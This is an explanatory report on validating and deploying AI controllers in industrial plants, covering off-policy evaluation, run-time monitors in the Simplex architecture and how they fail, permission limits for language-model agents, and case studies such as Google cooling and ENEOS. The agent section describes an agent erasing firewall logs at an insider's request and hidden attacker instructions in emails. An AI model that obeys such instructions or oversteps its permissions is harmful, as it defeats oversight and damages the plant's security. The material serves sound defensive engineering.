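$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} G_m \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(u_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_\beta(u_t \mid x_t)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of recorded periods and $G_m$ is the result of period $m$, such as its cost. The fraction divides the AI's probability $\pi$ of choosing setpoint $u_t$ when the plant is in state $x_t$ by the operators' probability $\pi_\beta$ of choosing it. For example, in 100 similar hours with one decision each, operators chose 12.0 in 80 hours and 11.8 in 20, while the AI would always choose 11.8. The 80 hours get a weight of 0 and the other 20 a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, so the estimate is the average result of those 20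 hours.

Records in which the operators matched the AI throughout become rarer as the sequence of decisions gets longer. If the operators have a 90% chance of choosing the AI's setpoint each time, they match it for a full hour (12 decisions) 28% of the time and for a full shift (96 decisions) about once in 25,000 shifts. The example column runs only 1,000 shifts a year.

The method depends on three assumptions.

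- **Operators sometimes did what the AI would do.** Many industrial controllers always respond to the same state in the same way, so the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* points out that the weight is zero wherever the AI disagrees. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) offers a partial way out. If similar situations lead to similar results, the records can still give an upper and a lower bound, though no single estimate.
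- **The records contain everything relevant that the operators knew.** *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives the example of clinicians, whose reasons for a treatment must all be in the data. In a plant, somebody may phone the control room to warn of a difficult feed, and the operator raises the steam in advance. The low setpoints in the archive then come mostly from easy hours, which makes an AI that prefers low setpoints look better than it is. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) again offers bounds for such cases.
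- **The plant has not changed.** Last year's results came from a cleaner reboiler.

A plant can satisfy the first two by choosing some actions at random and recording the probability of each choice, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) explains for systems that recommend content. The test is then no longer purely passive. On the example column, a program could pick randomly between 11.9 and 12.1, values the engineers already consider safe. It would have to hold each value for hours, because steam affects the column for longer than a recommendation affects a reader.

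*AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, recommends both silent trials and off-policy evaluation before a live trial. According to the 2025 survey, off-policy evaluation needs more work before process plants can rely on it. If a plant has a decent simulator, simulation from the point of disagreement is probably the better choice. Without one, the plant's operators may have to accept that they don't know what the AI's decision would have led to.

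### Why agreement during advice is weak evidence

Once the AI's recommendations appear on the screen, operators carry out some of them, which provides some of the missing outcomes. Vendors tend to treat this stage as the proof that the AI works. *How AI Implementation Works in Process Industries*, by Imubit, which sells AI for plant optimisation, describes it as the validation step before automatic control, in which operators test the model against their own judgement and build trust in it.

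Once operators see the AI's recommendation, their judgement is no longer independent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates alone and then with an AI's advice. On average they moved 0.51 of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, and the pull seemed to be stronger under time pressure. If operators behaved the same way, one who would have chosen 12.0 would settle on 11.8 after seeing a recommendation of 11.6. The gap between operator and AI would halve without any improvement in the AI. Poursoltan and colleagues note that agreement may also reflect overreliance.

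One remedy is to ask operators for their own setpoint before they see the recommendation. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) suggests this order for separating real agreement from influence, but warns that a recommendation shown second may also sway people. According to *Who Goes First?* (2022), an earlier experiment found that asking people first improved their predictions only marginally. The method is useful here for measuring how much the recommendation influences operators. They won't enter 96 setpoints a shift twice, so a plant would do this for a small random sample.

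In a stronger design, a program decides at random before each shift whether the operators will see the AI's recommendations. The AI runs and logs every recommendation either way. Hospitals have tested alerts like this. In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, the software generated alerts for every clinician in the trial but displayed them to only half. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* randomised patients instead, and logged alerts for the control group without displaying them. The log of hidden recommendations identifies the moments when the AI would have given advice, so researchers can compare them with similar moments when the advice was visible.

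Suppose operators choose a setpoint within 0.1 of the AI's 60% of the time in hidden shifts and 85% of the time in visible ones. The display then accounts for 25 percentage points of the agreement. Engineers who ran only visible shifts would have measured 85% and credited all of it to the AI. Suppose also that the column uses an average of 12.00 tonnes of steam an hour in hidden shifts and 11.85 in visible ones, with equally clean product. Showing the recommendations then saves about 1,200 tonnes of steam a year, which is a far better reason to use them than any agreement rate.

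The design has weaknesses. Operators who learn in visible shifts that 11.8 works will use it in hidden shifts too, which shrinks the difference between them. Randomising whole crews would reduce this problem, but a plant has only a handful of crews, and they differ in skill. Each shift also starts with the column as the previous shift left it, so engineers may want to exclude the first few hours. Most importantly, the trial measures how operators perform with the AI's advice. They may have refused its worst proposals, which an AI acting alone would have carried out.

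AI support for rare emergencies has to be tested in a simulated control room, since no plant will stage a real emergency. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant and 92 participants in four groups of 23. One group had no system for sorting and prioritising alarms, and another had AI support. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) also used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Its AI showed the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm went off, while a comparison group had only written procedures on the screen. Simulation can give every group the same emergency. However, most of the 92 participants were master's students or junior engineers with an average age of 25, and operators with twenty years' experience may treat advice quite differently.

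### False alarms and the Experion Operations Assistant

Warnings are easier to test than setpoints in shadow operation. The AI's forecast doesn't affect whether the column floods, so engineers can check every forecast against what happened. They have to count false alarms as well as correct warnings.

Suppose a model forecasts once an hour whether the example column will flood in the next hour. It makes 8,000 forecasts a year, and the column floods in 20 of the hours they cover. The model correctly predicts flooding for 90% of those 20 hours and raises a false alarm for 2% of the rest.

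| | Flooding follows | No flooding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | about 160 | about 178 |
| No alarm | 2 | about 7,820 | about 7,822 |
| Total | 20 | 7,980 | 8,000 |

Only about one alarm in ten is real, because the 2% false alarm rate applies to 7,980 quiet hours, while the 90% detection rate applies to just 20 hours. The share of correct forecasts is also a poor measure of the model's usefulness. This model is right 98% of the time, but a model that never raised an alarm would be right 99.75% of the time.

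Whether one real alarm in ten is good enough depends on what the operator has to do in response. An alarm would sound about every 45 hours. If the operator only has to look at a pressure trend for five minutes, the false alarms would waste about 13 hours a year, which is little time for 18 warnings of flooding. If the operator cuts the feed every time, one in ten is probably too few. To make half of the alarms real at the same detection rate, engineers would need to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.23%.

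False alarms are harder to count once operators see the warnings. If operators act on a correct warning and prevent the column from flooding, the warning looks false. Poursoltan and colleagues describe the same effect in hospitals, where a useful model can seem to lose accuracy because staff prevent the events it predicts. A plant should therefore measure false alarms during shadow operation, or continue to hide the warnings from operators on some shifts afterwards.

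The Honeywell assistant that Ford cited, the Experion Operations Assistant, is a commercial example of such a warning system. It combines a plant's historical and live data. TotalEnergies tried it at Port Arthur on a delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. This was a demanding place to start because such units have narrow operating limits and conditions that change quickly, as the trade publication BIC Magazine notes.

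In preliminary results, Honeywell (2025) reported that the assistant had forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Honeywell (2026) gave an average of 5 to 10 minutes across all the pilots, which also included Chevron. Ford's "up to ten minutes" for Port Arthur is hard to reconcile with an average of 12 unless he meant a different period. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) and BIC Magazine repeated Honeywell's figures without adding their own measurements.

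Neither announcement gives the number of false alarms, missed events or hours of operation. At the example column's ratio, five correct warnings would come with about 44 false ones, but the real number could be zero or several hundred. The announcements also include no comparison with shifts that lacked the assistant, and Honeywell doesn't explain how it established that the "potential" events would have happened if operators had not stepped in.

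The average lead time can also hide warnings that come too late. Four warnings given 5 minutes ahead and one given 40 minutes ahead average 12 minutes, but an operator who needs 10 minutes to respond would have been too late for the first four.

The pilots suggest that the assistant can produce some early warnings in a real control room. They provide much less support for letting it act, because a system can warn of a flood ten minutes ahead and still respond wrongly, for example by adding steam. Yet the same 5 to 10 minutes reappeared in the launch of Experion Cognition, a platform that SME Channels' *Honeywell Unveils AI-Powered Experion Cognition* describes as including the assistant. According to Autocar Professional's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform for Autonomous Control Room Operations at Borouge Facility*, the platform's agents manage anomalies on the operators' behalf.

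## Giving AI control within fixed limits

While the AI only gives advice, an operator can ignore a bad recommendation. Once the AI can write setpoints into the control system, software has to catch the mistakes that people miss.

### One control cycle

On the example column, the AI reads the latest temperatures, pressures and flows every five minutes and proposes a steam setpoint. The control system may use the setpoint only if it passes a small checking program. This program should run in the control system, so that a fault on the AI's computer can't switch it off.

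| Check | Condition on the example column | Example of what it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Readings are less than a minute old, within the meter's range and not frozen | A dead wire or a stuck gauge |
| Range | Setpoint is between 11.4 and 12.6 tonnes an hour | A proposal of 21.0 |
| Rate of change | Setpoint moves by at most 0.1 every five minutes | A sudden jump after a model error |
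| Process state | No increase while the pressure difference across the column is above 65 millibars | More steam for a flooding column |
| Permission | The column is in steady running and the AI is switched on | An AI that acts during start-up |

The program checks data quality first because the AI and some of the other checks depend on the same readings. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, recommend "reasonableness checks" to confirm that incoming values lie within a plausible range. A plausible value can still be wrong, so the program also looks for a temperature that has changed by less than a tenth of a degree in ten minutes.

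If the AI proposes 12.4 when the steam is at 12.0, the program could trim the proposal to 12.1 or reject it. Trimming keeps the AI running but can hide a fault. If the AI proposed 11.0 every time, the result would always be 11.4, and the column would in effect run on a number an engineer had typed in. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes how an AI's behaviour can come to mimic the limiter in this way when the limits are too simple. On the example column, the program therefore rejects the proposal, leaves the setpoint alone and logs the event. After three rejections in a row, it hands control to the fallback controller.

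When the operator must approve each action, the program sends the operator only proposals that pass the checks. It has to repeat the checks after the operator accepts, because a proposal accepted at 08:04 may be based on readings from 08:00. If the proposal passes again, the program sends the setpoint to the flow controller, which moves the valve. An unanswered proposal should lapse when the next one arrives. These steps don't address whether people can judge so many proposals well.

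The AI may also stop sending proposals. The flow controller would then hold the last setpoint, which is harmless for a while, but nothing would adjust the steam when the feed changed. A *watchdog timer* guards against this. On the example column, it counts down from six minutes and restarts whenever a new proposal arrives. If it reaches zero, the fallback controller takes over. Some systems check only for a regular "heartbeat" signal, but a program may keep sending one after its model has frozen.

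*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) adds a precaution for crashes halfway through a cycle. The simple controller calculates its command first and places it in the output. The complex controller's command replaces it only after passing a check, so if the complex controller or the check crashes, a safe command is already in place.

### Choosing the range and rate

The AI can move the steam flow up to 0.6 tonnes an hour, or 5%, either side of the usual 12.0. A 3% saving would need an average of about 11.64, which is within this range.

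The limit on the rate of change gives others time to notice a mistake. If the last good setpoint was 12.0 at 08:00, the AI can set 12.1 at 08:05 and reach 12.6 at 08:30, so an operator or an alarm has 30 minutes before the steam reaches its limit. The AI needs six moves to get that far, compared with three in the earlier flooding scenario, where it added 0.2 at a time.

Thirty minutes is enough only if people can notice the problem, find the cause and correct it in that time. Suppose the rising pressure difference triggers an alarm after 10 minutes, the operator needs 10 minutes to work out what is happening, and the column takes 5 minutes to respond. That leaves 5 minutes to spare. For impurity, 30 minutes is too short because the laboratory takes two hours to return a result, so the engineers must choose a lower limit at which the plant could still use or reprocess two hours of product.

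A slower rate would give more warning but make the AI less useful. At 0.05 every five minutes, the AI would take an hour to reach a limit, but it would also take 30 minutes instead of 15 to make a 0.3 change for a new feed. Even at 0.1, the AI would take half an hour to cut the steam from 12.0 to 11.4 on a flooding column. The limits should therefore apply only to the AI, so that operators and the fallback controller can cut the steam at once.

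### Handing control over without a jump

The fallback controller on the example column is the simple rule that keeps steam in proportion to feed:

$$s = rq + b$$

Here $s$ is the steam setpoint, $q$ is the feed flow, $r$ is a fixed ratio and $b$ is a correction that is normally zero. With a feed of 40 tonnes an hour and a ratio of 0.3, the rule gives 12.0.

Suppose the AI stops responding while the steam is at 11.7. Switching straight to the rule would raise the steam by 0.3 at once, three times the most the AI could change it in one move. Engineers avoid this jump with *bumpless transfer*. The fallback controller starts with $b = -0.3$, so its first setpoint equals the existing 11.7. It then raises $b$ to zero in steps of 0.1 every five minutes, and the steam reaches 12.0 after 15 minutes.

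A fallback controller with an integral term, like the flow controller's, needs another precaution. While the AI is in charge, the fallback controller cannot correct its error, so the integral keeps growing and could cause a large jump at the switch. Restarting the integral at zero and setting the starting value to $u_0 = u_{\text{now}} - Ke$ prevents this, because the formula then gives exactly the present output, $u_{\text{now}}$.

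If the pressure difference reaches 70 millibars, the column is about to flood. The fallback controller then cuts the steam to 11.0 immediately, because preventing a flood matters more than changing the steam smoothly.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of returning control to the AI. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the warning condition clears. If the pressure difference hovered around 70 millibars, control could switch back and forth every minute, which wears out valves. A *latched* system keeps the fallback controller in charge until a separate condition holds. For the example column, a sensible condition is that the pressure difference has stayed below 50 millibars for half an hour, the steam is back within the AI's range, and an operator has looked into the cause and switched the AI back on. The AI's first proposal should start from the current setpoint.

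### The Simplex architecture and run-time assurance

Fixed limits don't adjust to conditions in the plant, but 12.4 tonnes of steam may be harmless on one day and flood the column on another. *Run-time assurance* checks each action against the plant's current state. Its best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*, which combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple fallback controller and a monitor that chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to test new controllers safely on critical systems and to update control software while the system was running. Introducing AI into a plant involves similar tasks.

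The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, detected that the jet was about to crash, rolled its wings level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system has only this one recovery manoeuvre, which engineers verified in advance.

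The monitor has to check whether the plant can be kept within its limits, as well as whether it is within them now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. Simplex therefore permits an action only if the fallback controller could still bring the plant back to safety afterward.

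In symbols, let $x$ be the present state of the plant and $u$ the AI's proposed action. A model $f$ of the plant predicts the next state, $x^+ = f(x,u)$. Let $\phi_i(x^+)$ be the state after the fallback controller has then run the plant for $i$ steps. The monitor accepts $u$ only if

$$\phi_i(x^+) \in A \ \text{ for } i = 0, \dots, N-1 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_N(x^+) \in B$$

$A$ is the set of states that break no safety constraint. $B$ is a smaller set inside $A$ where the fallback controller can keep the plant indefinitely. The condition therefore requires the plant to stay in $A$ throughout its return to $B$.

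Suppose the example column floods at a pressure difference of 80 millibars and is well clear of flooding below 50. An increase in steam adds 4 millibars before the next decision. If the fallback controller then cuts the steam, the pressure difference rises by another 9 before it starts to fall, because liquid is already building up. At 62 millibars, the predicted peak after an increase is 62 + 4 + 9 = 75, so the monitor can allow the increase. At 68, the peak would be 81, so the monitor must block the increase, even though 68 itself is safe. An increase is acceptable only from below 67. The limit of 65 in the table of checks leaves 2 millibars for gauge error.

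If the plant starts in a state from which the fallback controller can recover, every action the monitor accepts leads to another such state. When the monitor rejects an action, the fallback controller takes over while recovery is still possible. The plant therefore never reaches a state from which it cannot recover, provided the model and the readings are right. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this argument does not depend on how the main controller works, so a plant can update its AI without repeating the proof.

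A plant without a good predictive model can use a safety margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique, in which engineers calculate the most the state could change between two checks and set the monitor to switch to the fallback controller that much earlier. In the example column, the pressure difference rises by 9 millibars after a cut, so recovery is possible only up to 71 millibars. If the pressure difference can rise by at most 1 millibar a minute, a monitor that checks every five minutes must switch at 66, but one that checks every minute can wait until 70. Checking more often than the AI acts therefore gives the AI more room to operate.

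The proof normally requires a fallback controller that engineers have verified beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this requirement with checks during operation. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the fallback controller in such a system proposes a complete path back to safety, and the monitor checks that path. If the controller later fails to find a new safe path, the system follows the last one that passed. This permits a more capable fallback controller, perhaps even a neural network, but makes the system rely more heavily on the model that predicts the path. A steam rule that operators already understand is probably a better fallback for a column.

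The fallback controller must also not take over too often. One pilot said in a study that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. The developers therefore measured when pilots would pull up to avoid the ground, and set the system to act later. A plant could similarly compare its switching point with when experienced operators cut the steam.

### Where the guarantee fails

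The guarantee holds for the plant in the model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes invalid if the real plant differs significantly from it. Suppose deposits in the column increase the later rise in pressure difference from 9 millibars to 14. At a pressure difference of 64 millibars, the monitor still predicts a peak of 64 + 4 + 9 = 77 and accepts more steam, but the real peak is 82 and the column floods. Engineers can use the worst plausible rise in the calculation instead of the expected one, but the AI then has to stop adding steam at a lower pressure difference, even when the column is clean.

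Bad sensors defeat the monitor more directly. Abdi and colleagues state that their method assumes faults do not alter sensor readings. If a blocked line makes a gauge read 50 millibars when the true value is 75, the AI, the monitor and the fallback controller may all act on the false reading. A second gauge with its own line would help, as long as the program responds when the two disagree. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which is reasonable because a pilot is normally flying. With an AI in charge, the same rule would leave the AI running without protection. A plant should instead take control away from the AI as soon as the monitor loses a sensor it needs.

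Actions that are each permitted can also be dangerous together. Suppose one AI controls the steam and another controls the feed, and a step by either adds 4 millibars. At 64 millibars, each monitor predicts a peak of 77 and accepts the step. When both AIs act at once, the peak is 81. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) handles such cases with contracts, in which each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others meet their own guarantees. For the column, a contract could limit each AI to a rise of 2 millibars per cycle, or let only one of them act at a time.

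Two safe responses may also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that avoids the ground by flying into forbidden airspace. Engineers can build one system that accounts for both dangers, which costs more, or let separate systems handle the most urgent danger first and accept that the aircraft may break the other limit.

The monitor can also fail. The original Simplex design protects against faults in the complex controller, but Abdi and colleagues note that an operating-system fault can crash the fallback controller or the monitor. Adding a second AI as a monitor may not help much if both learned from the same data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicated components remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in systems that learn. A monitor that uses a different method or different sensors is less likely to make the same mistake.

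### Keeping the safety system independent

The safety system has to work when the AI, the monitor and the fallback controller have all failed. Suppose those three together fail to stop a dangerous rise in pressure in 1 case in 10, and the safety system fails in 1 case in 100. If the failures are independent, both protections fail in 1 case in 1,000. But if both rely on the same pressure gauge, and it fails to show the rise in 1 case in 200, they both fail at least that often, which is five times as often as if they were independent.

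Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Primatech's *Common Cause Failure in SIL Determination* explains that such failures affect the risk calculations many plants use under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries. The standard requires a plant to determine how reliable each safety function has to be, and it has requirements on preventing common-cause failures. A plant that counts its ordinary control system as a layer of protection may credit it with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, unless it builds and manages that system to the same standard. The AI's checks and fallback controller normally belong to the control system, so they cannot justify a weaker safety system.

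A safety system can be independent of the control system without being in a separate cabinet. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, says older safety systems were typically isolated from the control system, but integrated designs are increasingly common. Integrated designs keep the two systems apart through measures such as separate processors, dedicated input and output modules, and different hardware and software. An AI may read data from the safety system, but it should not be able to change the safety system's settings or bypass its sensors.

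An AI can make a plant more dangerous without changing the safety system. Suppose the pressure rises far enough to require a shutdown once in ten years under human operators, but once a year under an AI that runs the plant closer to the limit. A safety system that fails 1 time in 100 would then fail to shut the plant down once in 100 years on average, instead of once in 1,000. Engineers need to check how often the AI triggers the safety system and update the risk calculation.

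TR 5469 includes this effect in its example classification of AI uses. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition has these levels:

- **A:** AI works inside a safety-related system, either making decisions (A1) or, for example, only diagnosing faults (A2).
- **B:** Engineers use AI only while developing such a system.
- **C:** AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the plant needs it.
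- **D:** AI has no effect on the safety function because the two are sufficiently separate.

The steam AI would belong at level C unless engineers could show that it does not affect the safety system. The classification also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report came out. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. In the example, models at levels A to C must be static, while an AI at level D may continue to learn. Keeping AI out of the shutdown logic is not enough to make it acceptable, because a Class III model has no accepted route to use even at level C.

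ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes methods and risks but is not a standard that a plant can certify against. A catalogue still listed it as current in August 2026. Its intended successor is the TS 22440 series. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, reports no change in scope. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Any vendor claiming compliance with TS 22440 at that point could only have meant a draft.

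### Limits for language-model agents

A program can easily check whether a setpoint lies between 11.4 and 12.6, but an agent's action may be a database command, an email or a change to an alarm. An agent's limits are therefore mostly permissions.

| Limit on the steam AI | Equivalent for an agent | Example on the column |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Read-only access | Reads a copy of the maintenance records |
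| Permitted range | Short list of permitted tools | Can search records and draft a report, nothing else |
| Rate limit | Cap on actions per hour | At most five draft work orders a shift |
| Watchdog timer | Permission that expires | Write access ends with the task |
| Approval before action | Approval for irreversible or high-impact actions | A person confirms before a record is deleted |
| Fallback controller | Stop and ask a person | An unclear request goes to the shift supervisor |

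ASD's ACSC and its partners use an invented example to show why instructions to an AI agent cannot replace limits on its permissions. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. An insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. If it had no write access to the logs, it could not change them, however the request was worded.

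The agencies recommend checking permissions at every request, because an approval granted at start-up may be out of date by the time someone exploits it. They also say agents should not be able to extend their own permissions. Credentials should expire when the job is complete. For example, an agent that needs to update one pump's maintenance record could get write access to that record for ten minutes.

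They also recommend separating agents that read from agents that act. An agent that reads supplier emails may come across hidden instructions from an attacker. If it can only pass a summary to a second agent, and that agent has a short list of permitted actions, the attacker can do less damage. The separation is incomplete, because the summary may still contain the instructions. Permitted tools can also be harmful in combination, as with the steam and feed changes. An agent that can read confidential recipes and send emails can leak the recipes, even though each permission looks reasonable by itself.

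Physical actions need more safeguards than a list of permitted tools. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for laboratories that AI runs through robots, points out that a correctly written command can still cause a fire. Its procedure requires the system to record the request, reserve the equipment, simulate the action and test the result against safety limits before acting, then confirm the outcome. A failure at any step aborts the procedure and triggers a rollback. In a plant, a rollback can restore a setpoint or a database entry, but it can't separate two chemicals that have mixed, so a person must still approve irreversible actions beforehand.

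*From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the language model out of real-time control altogether, because using it there is "a proposition fraught with risk". Instead, an agent writes an ordinary control program, which runs the equipment. In a demonstration, an agent wrote and installed programs for a sorting line in which three coloured lights stood in for the conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. Once given the task, it completed both test cases without human intervention.

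An advantage of this approach is that engineers can read and test a fixed program before it controls anything. The demonstration skipped that review and involved only three lights, so it shows little about how such a program would handle a real plant. Liu and colleagues list the correctness and timing of generated programs as unsolved problems. On the example column, an agent could draft a new steam rule, but engineers should put it through the same replay, simulator and rig tests as any other controller before installing it.

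## Plants that moved from advice to automatic control

Google, the Japanese chemical company ENEOS Materials and the oil company Aramco have each let AI control working equipment, and the petrochemical company Borouge has tried this in a live plant. The companies differ in how gradually they handed over control, and even more in how well outsiders can judge the results.

### Google's data centres

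Google's first AI system for cooling data centres recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other equipment, and data-centre managers decided whether to use them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Google had tested the technology for about two years before expanding its use in 2016.

eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) reported that the tests cut cooling energy by 40% and total energy by 15%. Both figures can be right only if cooling took 37.5% of all the energy, which seems far too high for Google. Its published efficiency ratio for 2025 is 1.09, which means that everything except computing took about 8% of the energy (Google counts cooling in that 8%). The 15% probably refers to this overhead. At today's ratio, a 40% cut in cooling energy would save at most about 3% of the total.

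*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators themselves asked for automatic control, telling the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google announced automatic control in August 2018, but its performance graph begins in September 2017, so the advice stage may have lasted little more than a year.

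Every five minutes, the AI reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain and checks the rest against the operators' safety constraints. The local control system then checks the chosen action again. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and the ordinary rules take over smoothly. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

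Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% lower at launch than before AI control, and about 30% lower nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the further improvement to the growing amount of training data. However, the graph plots a trailing twelve-month average, so part of that improvement could come from the average including more months of AI control. Google made the measurements itself and compared one period with an earlier one.

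In August 2026, Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* still called Google's 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warned that such figures may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. Google's ratio of 1.09 measures how efficient its data centres are, but doesn't show how much AI contributes or whether the 2018 controller is still running.

### The trial in two commercial buildings

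A later experiment had a much better comparison. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted the data-centre algorithm to the chillers, pumps and cooling towers of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team came from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane.

For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and Trane's rule-based controller. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch, and they compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand so that savings from cooler weather would not be attributed to the AI. Energy use was 9% lower under the AI at one site and 13% lower at the other. Engineers had tuned the old controller beforehand, so savings might be larger in a typical building.

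The team had no accurate simulator and less than a year of old data. The controller that produced the data nearly always did the same thing in the same conditions, so the first models learned to predict energy use well from the weather and the load, without using the settings. Such a model could pass a replay or shadow test of its forecasts and still be useless for choosing an action.

The engineers caught this with small tests based on what they knew about the plant. For example, running two chillers at low load should use more energy than running one, so they changed the number of chillers in the model's input and checked whether the predicted energy use rose. Eventually they trained the model only on data from days when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. The AI also tried a promising but uncertain action 5% of the time, to learn from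 it.

Setting limits for the AI also took a lot of work. It had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. When conflicts between constraints left it with no permitted action, it returned control to the old controller. The AI could act only after the building's operator flipped a switch. In a rare published example of developers taking authority back from a model, the team also moved the decision about how many chillers to run from the learned model to a set of rules, because its effects lasted much longer than those of the other actions.

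The result is harder to carry over to a chemical plant because the team retrained the model every day and the trials were short. With daily retraining, the savings came from a series of models rather than one that engineers could have tested in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not classify the original data-centre system as reinforcement learning without clearer public evidence, because a controller that predicts energy use and then picks the best action could also be ordinary predictive control.

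### The ENEOS Materials column

At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Two valves must keep the liquid level steady while the column uses as much waste heat as possible, which saves steam. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature upsets this balance. Ordinary controllers and optimising software could not correct for these disturbances, so operators set both valves by hand.

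The operators had been choosing valve positions by hand, and the AI took over that job. It therefore did not bypass a working controller, although its direct control of the valves makes this seem a bolder step than Google's.

The project began in August 2020, when the business still belonged to the chemical company JSR. Yokogawa, which makes the plant's control system, developed the AI with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to control it. They checked the controller on past data, including how it responded to problems, and then on live data. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory.

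Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes an advice stage in which operators typed the AI's valve positions into the control system themselves. The AI then controlled the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. About 17 months had passed since the project began, though Yokogawa does not say how long each step took. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for almost a year, and ENEOS Materials agreed to adopt the AI in March 2023, according to Yokogawa (2023).

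The controller works within 5% of the target level, and the plant's existing interlocks still block unsafe operations. Staff can stop the AI and return to normal operation, which presumably means moving the valves by hand, since ordinary controllers had failed at this task. During the 35 days, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa did not mention these calls in its summary of the same period, "basically, no human intervention was required".

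Yokogawa reported a 40% cut in steam compared with manual control. According to a footnote in its announcement, this figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If 3.0 of the example column's 12.0 tonnes an hour served that purpose, a 40% cut would save 1.2 tonnes an hour, or 10% of all its steam. Yokogawa does not give the real column's total steam use, so the overall saving could be small or large.

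It is also unclear which controller the long trial tested. The 2023 announcement says the same AI model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown, but Yokogawa's later account says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. If the later account is right, the old version ran for the 35 days and the new one ran for the following year, so the trial is weaker evidence that one model can remain in use after a plant is modified.

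Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* cites a Yokogawa consultant who said in December 2025 that ENEOS was still using the AI, nearly four years after the first test. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that Yokogawa has since made this kind of control a standard function of its CENTUM control system, in a version launched on 19 November 2026. AI software wrote that article and no person reviewed it before publication, so the details need checking with Yokogawa.

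### The Fadhili gas plant

Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia uses the same algorithm on the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. A liquid called amine absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out so the plant can reuse the amine. Several AI agents control the unit. They are reinforcement-learning controllers and do not use language models.

Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes how Yokogawa introduced AI agents in three phases. The company first trained the agents in a detailed simulator and tested their responses to disturbances. It then introduced them one part of the unit at a time, and finally integrated them with the existing control system, leaving the plant's interlocks intact. The article mentions no stage in which the agents only gave advice, and it gives no duration for any phase.

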